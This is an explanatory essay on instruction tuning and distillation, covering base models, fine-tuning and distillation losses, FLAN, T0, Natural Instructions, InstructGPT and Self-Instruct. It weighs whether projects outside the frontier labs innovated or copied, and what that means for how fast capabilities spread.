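# Instruction tuning and distillation outside the frontier labs: innovation, copying and what each implies for risk

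## What instruction tuning and distillation are

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on many tasks, each stated as an instruction with a desired answer, so that the model will also follow instructions that were not in its training data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A project can use either without the other. In 2022 and 2023, university groups began to combine them by instruction-tuning small models on text generated by OpenAI's models.

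Six projects from 2021 to 2023 made instruction tuning widely known: Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0, Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Vicuna. Most of them came from universities, nonprofits or volunteer collaborations that could not have built a leading language model. Some observers conclude that people outside the big AI companies invent methods that move the field forward, while others conclude that they cheaply copy what those companies have already built. Which conclusion is right affects how fast we should expect dangerous abilities to spread, and the answer depends partly on what instruction tuning and distillation add to a model and what was already there.

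### The base model

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and by far the largest. Developers take an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and training can run over trillions of tokens. A model that has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions is called a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as one more piece of text to continue.

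OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the failings of GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, partly to its having learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do the task a user had in mind. In one example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests: explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, then the theory of relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. On the web, a line like that often appears in a list of similar lines, such as a page of essay questions, so more of the same is a good prediction.

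GPT-3 had very probably learned enough about the moon landing to describe it. Users of base models learned to get at such knowledge by writing a request as a document whose natural continuation was the answer, such as a page of questions with the first few already answered. So when a model starts to follow instructions after further training, it isn't obvious how much of the change is new learning and how much is easier access to what the model had already learned. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation for its own fine-tuning. It wrote that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. But that comparison doesn't measure what GPT-3 could do before fine-tuning.

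In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence by training four base models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the same mixture of instructions and answers. The average score over six tests ranged from 22.2 for OPT, which was pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was pretrained on two trillion. The models differed in more than the amount of text, so the comparison can't show which part of pretraining caused the gap. But it does show that the same instruction data can lead to scores that differ by a factor of two, depending on pretraining that someone else did earlier at far greater cost.

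The distinction between base models and tuned ones has become less clear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate phase of training that often includes text formatted as instructions and answers, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models use such data. A recent "base" model may therefore respond to a plain request far better than GPT-3 did, even before formal instruction tuning.

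### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually instruction-tune a base model by supervised fine-tuning. They collect instructions, each paired with a good answer, and continue training the model on these pairs. The model still predicts the next token, but the text it learns to predict is now always an answer to a request.

Write *x* for the instruction and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the desired answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

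$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and each term is the probability the model gives to the correct next token of the answer, given the instruction and the correct answer so far. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or about 2.41. The second token contributes two thirds of the loss because the model gave it the lowest probability. The loss doesn't account for how much a token matters, so a wrong date and an unexpected turn of phrase add the same amount if the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases.

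The sum excludes the instruction's tokens. The model uses them as context, but training does not reward it for predicting them, since the user will supply the instruction. Wang and colleagues' version of the formula gives every input token a weight of zero.

This is a convention, and possibly not the best one. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the instruction and the answer, using five base models and three datasets. The standard weighting did not give the best average result in any of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. Part of that margin must come from how the comparison was designed, because the best of 35 settings, picked on the same tests that measure the gain, will usually beat any one fixed setting by luck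 alone. Some of the gains are well under 1%, but others are above 15%, and those are harder to dismiss as luck.

### Distillation by matching probabilities

The loss above does not depend on who wrote the answers, which may come from people, old datasets or another model. Training on another model's answers is a kind of distillation, though in the original kind the student had access to much more than the teacher's answers.

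Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They started by observing that a classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers carry information. For a picture of a BMW, a good classifier gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two reflects something the classifier has learned about which things look alike, which is missing from the plain label "car".

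To pass this information on, they softened the teacher's probabilities. A network computes a raw score *v*ᵢ for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and a student could all but ignore the last two. At *T* = 5 they are about 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The student computes its own probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature, and training minimises

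$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues found that it also helped to add a second, more lightly weighted term for the correct label.

They tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single parameter that held its probability for "3" too low, though they tuned that correction on the test set. The student had learned about the digit from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

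### Imitation, when only text is available

The same method works for language. At each position the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, typically somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 of them, and the student tries to match them all. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, working on machine translation, asked what would happen if the student matched the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so they replaced the teacher's entire distribution with one output *ŷ*, the best translation that a search through the teacher's likely outputs could find:

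$$-\sum_{y} p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is again the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answer in place of a person's. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher and lost little quality, even though the approximation looks very poor. For translation between German and English, a single output of this kind held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

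Kim and Rush owned their teacher, so they could use its probabilities as well as its text, and in some experiments they used both. Someone who wants to learn from a company's proprietary model usually has only the text. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) explain that the company offers its model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text but hides the training data, the architecture and the next-token probabilities. They call distillation from such text alone "imitation". In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still treat this constraint as the ordinary condition for anyone who distils from GPT-5 or Claude, and they name fine-tuning on the teacher's text, as in Alpaca and Vicuna, as the standard response.

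Imitation has other drawbacks besides losing the probabilities of the tokens the teacher didn't choose. Chen and colleagues point out that the student sees only good answers, so it gets no signal about its own characteristic mistakes. It also learns to continue answers that are flawless so far, but in use it must continue its own text, where an early error can lead to later ones. Both problems apply equally to fine-tuning on answers that people wrote. They seem more serious when the teacher is much stronger than the student, because the student's own text will then differ more from its training data.

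Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In this method, people rank several of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict those rankings as a score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike fine-tuning on given answers or distillation, this method doesn't give the model a set text or a teacher's probabilities to reproduce.

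### Frontier labs, outsiders and follower companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the current best, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A follower company trains large models of its own but is behind the frontier labs. An outsider is a university group, nonprofit or volunteer collaboration that cannot train a frontier base model itself. A follower company may have thousands of times the computing power of a university group, so its success with distillation is weak evidence of what the university group could do.

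The definitions centre on the base model because most of the money is spent on training it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia. In a survey of academic AI researchers from the same year, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips on which models train) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. Four GPUs are enough to fine-tune a small model but not to pretrain a large one.

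Outsiders can still train more modest base models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that counts as an outsider here, has released a family of them called OLMo, along with all of its training data. Of the six projects, only FLAN came from a frontier lab, Google. It is useful for comparison because it shows what a frontier lab did with instruction tuning at about the time outsiders were working on it, but its results are not evidence of what outsiders can do.

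### The two readings

These projects can be read as innovation, with outsiders producing methods that advance the field, or as copying, with outsiders cheaply reproducing what frontier labs had already built. Both can be true of the same project, as when a group invents a new way to collect training data and then has a frontier lab's model write the data. Showing innovation requires a method that was new and that others found worth adopting, while showing copying requires a student model that ends up closer to its teacher than the student's base model was.

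Imitation could bring a student model closer to its teacher in capability or in manner. The stronger claim is that it copies capability, meaning the facts a model recalls correctly, the working programs it writes and the problems it solves. Gudibande and colleagues noted a growing sentiment in the technology world of 2023 that proprietary models would soon have no advantage, which makes sense only if capability copies well. The more modest claim is that imitation copies manner, meaning the confident tone, the tidy structure and the habit of answering the question at all, which a student could acquire without gaining any new knowledge.

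The fine-tuning loss gives some reason to expect a student model to pick up its teacher's style first. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small models to operate websites, using a frontier model to rewrite the steps where the small models went wrong. They measured how improbable each part of the rewritten text was under the student model. The teacher's reasoning was the improbable part, with some components reaching up to ten times the student's usual level on their measure. The action that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the loss. Training therefore mostly pushed the student toward the teacher's wording. Ishmam and Marino caution that the improbable passages mix style with real content, and web navigation is a narrow setting, so this is at best suggestive about chatbots.

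It matters whether a project copied the teacher model's capability or only its manner. If capability is easy to copy, the limits a frontier lab puts on its own model help only for a short time, because anyone who can query the model can soon have another without them. If only manner can be copied, the lab keeps its lead, but the copies seem better than they are, both to their users and to anyone trying to judge how far behind the outsiders are. A rater who compares two fluent answers can easily miss the difference. Tests with checkable answers work better, provided they compare the student with its own base model under a good prompt, since otherwise abilities that came from pretraining are wrongly attributed to the teacher.

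## Turning existing datasets into instructions: Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0

Supervised fine-tuning needs many instructions paired with good answers. By 2021, researchers had built hundreds of labelled datasets for tasks such as translating a sentence, judging whether a review is positive or answering a question about a passage. Each dataset contained inputs and correct outputs, but usually no description of the task that a language model could read. Three projects that year added these descriptions and trained models on the result: Natural Instructions, led from the Allen Institute for AI; FLAN, from Google; and T0, from BigScience, an open research collaboration. None of them needed a stronger model to write answers, because the datasets already included correct ones.

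All three projects tested their models on types of tasks the models had not been trained on. A test is zero-shot when the model gets only a description of the task, and few-shot when the prompt also contains a few worked examples.

### From a labelled dataset to a training example

Natural language inference is a standard task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A dataset stores each case as a premise, a hypothesis and the number of the correct label. An invented example has the premise "The museum closes at five every day", the hypothesis "You can visit the museum at eight in the evening" and the label 2, for contradiction.

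A template is a piece of text with gaps for these fields, plus a rule that turns the label into words. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced T0, gives this example: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The possible answers are "yes", "maybe" and "no". Filled in with the museum case, the template becomes "If the museum closes at five every day is true, is it also true that you can visit the museum at eight in the evening?", and the model should answer "no".

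Another template might tell the model to read the premise, ask whether the hypothesis follows, and end with a list of options: "yes", "impossible to say", "no". The facts and the correct answer stay the same, but the wording and layout change, so the model benefits less from memorising one format. Some templates reverse the task. They might ask the model for a sentence that contradicts the premise, with the hypothesis as the desired answer. One labelled case can therefore yield many training examples without further labelling.

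The next step is to mix the datasets, whose sizes differ enormously. If training drew examples in proportion to size, a few giant datasets would crowd out the rest. FLAN's developers capped the size that counts. A dataset with *n*ᵢ examples supplies a share

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

of the training examples, where *K* was 3,000. A dataset of 30,000 examples then appears three times as often as one of 1,000, instead of thirty times as often. T0's developers used a similar cap with a much higher limit.

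The developers then fine-tune a base model on the mixture with the usual supervised fine-tuning loss and test it on held-out tasks. The test depends heavily on what "held-out" means. A second inference dataset is not really a new kind of task for a model that has already trained on one. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the FLAN paper, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) grouped their datasets into clusters by type of task and removed a whole cluster from training before testing on any part of it. When they tested inference, they also removed the paraphrase-detection datasets, which were too similar. They had to fine-tune a separate model for each cluster they tested. BigScience trained one main model and kept four kinds of task out of its training: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and telling apart the senses of a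 word.

Scoring answers to questions with fixed options is also difficult. T0's developers computed the probability that the model gave to each option and took the most probable one as its answer. But a model may split its probability between "no", "false", "incorrect" and other wordings of the same answer, so "no" can score lower than "yes" even when negative answers are more probable in total. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by listing the allowed options at the end of the prompt.

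### Where the instructions came from

Natural Instructions reused the detailed guidelines that dataset builders had written for crowdworkers, who do small annotation jobs online for pay. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the guidelines and raw annotations for nine datasets from their creators. They split each annotation job into its smallest self-contained steps. One dataset of science questions gave them six tasks, including writing a fact, combining two facts, writing a question and writing a wrong answer. In total they had 61 tasks with 193,000 examples.

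Natural Instructions uses a common layout for each task's guidelines, with a definition, things to avoid, points of emphasis, and good and bad examples with reasons. Editing the guidelines into this layout took between 5 and 34 hours per task. As a check on whether the instructions were clear, people who had not worked on the project answered 240 of the examples and got more than 96% right.

Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets in 12 clusters and wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. BigScience built a tool for writing templates and invited the research community to use it. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed, and their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts, soon held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the prompt,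 but contributors could otherwise be as inventive as they liked. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the writer poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

These ways of working led to very different instructions. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the successor to Natural Instructions, reports that task descriptions averaged 134 words in Natural Instructions, 25 in BigScience's collection and 8 in FLAN.

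### What the instructions add

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of their tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer matches the words and word order of a reference answer. BART scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions, and 32 with full instructions. The paper's summary reports this 19-point gain as 19%, although the score more than doubled. Both scores were far below the average of 66 that BART reached when they trained it separately on each test task's own data.

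The score of 13 is a low baseline, because a model without instructions gets an input with nothing to indicate what to do with it. It scored zero on classification. Comparing short and long instructions is more informative. A one-sentence prompt raised the average to 20, and adding the full definition raised it to 30. Classification gained the most from the definition, going from 7 to 50, probably because the categories are hard to guess from a single sentence. Removing the bad examples raised the score from 32 to 35.

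Two results suggest that instructions, and not just practice on many tasks, help a model with new tasks. When Mishra and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, the model with instructions improved on new tasks and the model without them did not. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of their model without instructions, one on bare inputs and outputs and the other with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse on held-out tasks than the model trained on instructions. The first version was at a disadvantage because the test included instructions and its training had not. But that can't fully explain the result, because the second version still did worse when it was tested with the same kind of labels used in its training.

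Varying the wording of prompts also helped, at least for T0. Sanh and colleagues compared training on one prompt per dataset with training on an average of 5.7. Using more prompts raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between prompts on 7. Adding the prompts that reverse the task raised the median again on 9 of the 11.

These results don't show that a model can do any task described to it. In Natural Instructions, BART scored 46 on question-writing tasks when its training data included other tasks of that kind, and 17 when it included none. The two figures come from different selections of tasks, so the exact gap means little, but it is large enough to suggest that much of the generalization was to tasks closely related to those in the training data.

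### Comparisons with GPT-3

FLAN and T0 became known largely for their results against GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of a 137-billion-parameter Google model, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. T0, with only 11 billion parameters, matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

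T0's result is more surprising than FLAN's because T0 is about 16 times smaller than GPT-3, and BigScience also measured it more strictly. For their count of 20, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on a separate set of labelled examples for each dataset that had one. Sanh and colleagues ruled out choosing prompts this way because it leaks information about the test task, and they reported the median score over all their prompts. They compared it with the single score OpenAI had published for GPT-3 on each dataset, which they suspected came from the best prompt OpenAI could find.

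GPT-3's score depended heavily on the prompt. Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts with it on one inference dataset. It got 58.8% right with OpenAI's own prompt, but the median for the other nine was about 53%, little better than guessing between two answers. The effect was even larger in Natural Instructions. With the full instructions, GPT-3 scored 24 and the fine-tuned BART, which is over a thousand times smaller, scored 32. When Mishra and colleagues removed the few examples of what not to do, GPT-3 rose to 44 and overtook BART, which scored 35.

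So beating GPT-3 on a given prompt does not show that the smaller model is more capable. The benefit of instruction tuning is partly reliability, meaning that the model does the task however the user phrases it. That is valuable, but it is different from gaining an ability that GPT-3 lacked.

Comparing each model with its own base model avoids some of these problems, because both have the same pretraining. T0 beat its base model on all 11 held-out datasets, using the same prompts. FLAN improved on its base model on most datasets after 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 250 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in pretraining. As with GPT-3, so little training suggests that tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to use. The evidence is stronger for natural language inference, because none of the tuning data for that test was about inference.

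### Where instruction tuning did not help

FLAN did poorly on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction. In HellaSwag, for example, a model reads the beginning of a short passage and picks the most sensible ending. A base model already does something very similar, so an instruction such as "choose the best ending" adds almost nothing. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-reference tasks, many of which use this format. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning is not useful where the instructions are largely redundant.

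Instructions can even lower a model's score. T0 failed to beat GPT-3 on only two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of what pronouns refer to). When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's score rose from about 34% to 58%, level with FLAN. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande, so redundant instructions explain only one of the two failures.

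FLAN's most discouraging result was that instruction tuning made smaller models worse at held-out tasks. It clearly helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but hurt those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, leaving it less able to handle new ones. If this result had held in general, the method would have been of little use to outsiders, who could rarely afford to work with larger models.

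But T0 improved at 11 billion parameters, and a version with 3 billion improved as well. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement, without testing either:

- **The base model.** Google's was a decoder-only model, which reads and writes text as one continuous sequence and had only ever learned to predict the next token. T0 began from T5, a Google model with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. T5 had first learned to fill in passages deleted from a text, which earlier studies had found to be a much more effective form of pretraining, and only then to predict the next token.
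- **The prompts.** BigScience's were longer and more inventive than FLAN's. This might also explain why extra prompts per dataset helped T0, while Wei and colleagues found that they made almost no difference to FLAN.

Later work at Google casts doubt on the capacity limit. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on up to about 1,800 tasks and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not in the training data. Scores kept rising with the number of tasks at every size except the smallest. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, T5-Base, which has about 250 million, should not have kept improving as the number of tasks grew to about 1,800.

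Of BigScience's two explanations, the base model seems more likely. Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN data, and it scored 41 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. Prompts like FLAN's evidently did not ruin that model. This evidence is indirect, since it includes no comparison with the untuned T5 or with a different type of model under otherwise identical conditions.

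### What OpenAI's customers asked for

FLAN and T0 did well on the kinds of test that researchers had used for years. OpenAI had different evidence in the requests that thousands of customers were sending to its models. While developing InstructGPT, the company's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the two public collections prepared a model for those requests.

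InstructGPT's training had three stages. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors had made up, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers in the ordinary way. In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. These rankings trained a reward model, which gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a numerical score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair of answers, the loss is

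$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *y*_w is the answer the contractor preferred, *y*_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round it is 1.31. So training pushes preferred answers above the alternatives.

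The third stage was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring each answer. The objective subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of the first-stage model. Without such a penalty, a model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Training on preferences made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in next-token prediction on pretraining text, which reversed most of the decline.

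To compare InstructGPT with models trained on these datasets, OpenAI fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data, and separately on about a million from T0's. Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been in the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of four points. Both tuned models beat plain GPT-3, but only performed about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen set of examples in its prompt.

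Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also thought it was hard for public datasets to cover a wide enough variety of inputs, or at least of the inputs real users care about.

Another of Ouyang and colleagues' results suggests that the data contributed at least as much to InstructGPT's lead as reinforcement learning did. They compared all their models with a baseline, which was GPT-3 after only the first stage of training, when it had learned to imitate the contractors' answers. The model tuned on FLAN's data won 30% of its comparisons with this baseline, and the one tuned on T0's data won 27%. All three models started from the same GPT-3 and had ordinary supervised fine-tuning,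 so some 13,000 prompts with answers in the right style did more for these users than a million examples of traditional tasks. The form of the loss may help to explain this. When the desired answer is "no", the loss covers one or two tokens, and the model learns nothing about how to organise a page of text.

The test favoured InstructGPT because its training and test prompts came from the same service, and some of the judges had written or ranked its training answers. A separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often, which eases the concern about the judges. The prompts may have suited InstructGPT, but they were still real requests, and on requests like these, a model trained on the public collections fell well short of what OpenAI could already build.

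### More tasks and a mixture of prompts

The outsiders next collected far more tasks. For Super-NaturalInstructions, 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project, assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 of the English tasks, called the result Tk-Instruct, and tested it on 119 others. It scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, against 52.1 for InstructGPT and 45.0 for GPT-3.

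This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two tests had little in common, and each model won on the kind of task it was built for. OpenAI tested the models on the requests it had designed InstructGPT to handle. Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test used by Wang and colleagues, who acknowledged that their tasks lean towards short answers.

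T0 scored 32.3, only two points above its untuned base model and four above a rule that copies the answer from one of the examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected that the style of the instructions was the cause. T0 had trained on brief prompts without examples, while their test used long definitions followed by two worked examples. A model can evidently learn to follow one style of instruction and largely fail to follow another.

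Wang and colleagues also tested whether it was more useful to collect more tasks or more examples of each task. Using the 3-billion-parameter T5, they found that each doubling of the number of training tasks added a roughly constant amount to the score, while adding examples of the same task stopped helping after about 64. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A model about a quarter as large, trained on 757 tasks, scored 48.0, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks. This was good news for groups short of computing power, since a community of volunteers can write more tasks even if it can't pretrain a larger model.

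Google then combined the collections. Flan-T5, which it released in late 2022, is T5 fine-tuned on the original FLAN datasets, BigScience's prompts, Super-NaturalInstructions and some new material on reasoning, dialogue and programming, 1,836 tasks in all. Longpre and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributed, starting every time from the same 3-billion-parameter T5. This makes their comparison of the collections much cleaner than the earlier contests with GPT-3. Scores on MMLU were:

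| Fine-tuning data | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| FLAN (2021) | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| BigScience's prompts | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| Flan-T5's combined collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |

Much of the gain came from how Google used the data. Flan-T5 trained on a mixture of zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and prompts that ask for written reasoning before the answer. Training on few-shot prompts helped a small model with zero-shot prompts too. Removing them lowered its few-shot score from 52.4 to 38.7 and its zero-shot score by three points. Removing the examples that swap a task's input and output lowered the zero-shot score by almost nine points, even with so many other tasks in the mixture.

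In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues weighted the sources equally and left them out one at a time. Leaving out the part of BigScience's collection that was not already in FLAN lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, more than leaving out any other source, including Google's own original FLAN data. Leaving out Super-NaturalInstructions changed the score by only half a point. These are small effects from single training runs, but they show that a frontier lab gained measurably from work that outsiders had published.

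Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters also scored higher on MMLU than OPT-IML, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, which was instruction-tuned on a very similar set of tasks. Longpre and colleagues credited the wording and mixture of their prompts but noted that the base models differed. That difference could be large, since T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, more than five times as many as OPT.

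### FLAN data in later open models

Outsiders were still using these datasets in 2025 and 2026, though as a small part of much larger mixtures. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe from the Allen Institute for turning a base model into an assistant. The expanded FLAN collection supplied 89,982 of its 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, just under 10%. The rest included real users' conversations with chatbots and problems written by language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of models from the same institute, lists almost exactly the same number of FLAN prompts, but they make up only 4% of a mixture of more than two million.

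Developers have also used FLAN earlier in training, in the midtraining phase that follows ordinary pretraining. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), FLAN supplied about 17% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mixture for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The share fell to 5% for Olmo 3. The developers kept FLAN because small trial runs showed that it improved question answering. Others have copied the practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, follows the OLMo 2 recipe for Steerling-8B, with FLAN making up 4.3% of the midtraining data.

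One experiment in *Olmo 3* gives an idea of what the old datasets still contribute. The developers added one source of data at a time to a base mixture of 100,000 examples and fine-tuned OLMo 2 on each combination. One source, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. The table compares it with FLAN on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks; GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

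| Training data | Average of eight tests | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 29.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
| With FLAN | 30.3 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 5.8 |
| With WildChat | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 19.2 |

FLAN helped with reasoning and mathematics but left the AlpacaEval score unchanged, while WildChat more than tripled it. Ouyang and colleagues had found the same division with GPT-3 more than three years earlier. Datasets with short, checkable answers improve a model on problems that have such answers, but they do little for the open-ended requests that make up most of what people ask. OpenAI had paid contractors to write answers to open-ended requests. In WildChat, OpenAI's models wrote the answers, and for the final version of Olmo 3 the developers replaced those from older models with answers from GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model.

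## Having a model write its own training tasks: Self-Instruct

Even with 88 contributors, Super-NaturalInstructions leaned towards tasks that researchers already studied. No university could match OpenAI's supply of customer requests and contractor-written answers. A good training task takes imagination to think up and knowledge to answer, and people who have to invent many tend to fall back on familiar ones.

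In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a base model invent tasks and answer them, then fine-tuned the same model on the results. Most of the team worked at universities or the Allen Institute for AI, and the lead author, Yizhong Wang, had also led Super-NaturalInstructions.

### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 as the base model, through OpenAI's API. Since GPT-3 only continues text, they wrote every request as an unfinished document. They and their labmates started the process by writing 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.

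To get new instructions, Self-Instruct gave GPT-3 a prompt that began with "Come up with a series of tasks:", listed eight existing instructions numbered 1 to 8, and ended with "Task 9:". Six of the eight came from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, which added variety. GPT-3 then continued the list, up to Task 15. One instruction it wrote was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

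Next, GPT-3 labelled the new task by whether it was a classification task, one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt showed 31 seed instructions, each labelled "Yes" or "No", followed by the new one. The right label for the vowel task is "No".

For a task like this, GPT-3 wrote an input first and then the output. The prompt showed several other tasks worked in full, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 supplied the input "hello" and the correct output, "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". Some instructions, such as a request for ways to make a school more eco-friendly, need no input, so GPT-3 could answer them directly.

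Writing the input first worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so almost every example would have had the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the possible labels first, then an input to fit each label.

The last step was a filter against repetition. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. In its usual form, on a scale from 0 to 1, this is

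$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the two instructions, and *ℓ* is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The vowel instruction has 12 words. Suppose GPT-3 later wrote "Given a sentence, find out its length and its number of verbs", which also has 12. The two share ten words in order, so the score is 20/24, or 0.83, and the filter rejects the newcomer. "Count the letters in this word, then say how many are vowels" shares only "word" and "vowels" with the original. It scores 0.17 and gets in, although it is the same task. The filter therefore keeps the wording varied but can't guarantee that the tasks are.

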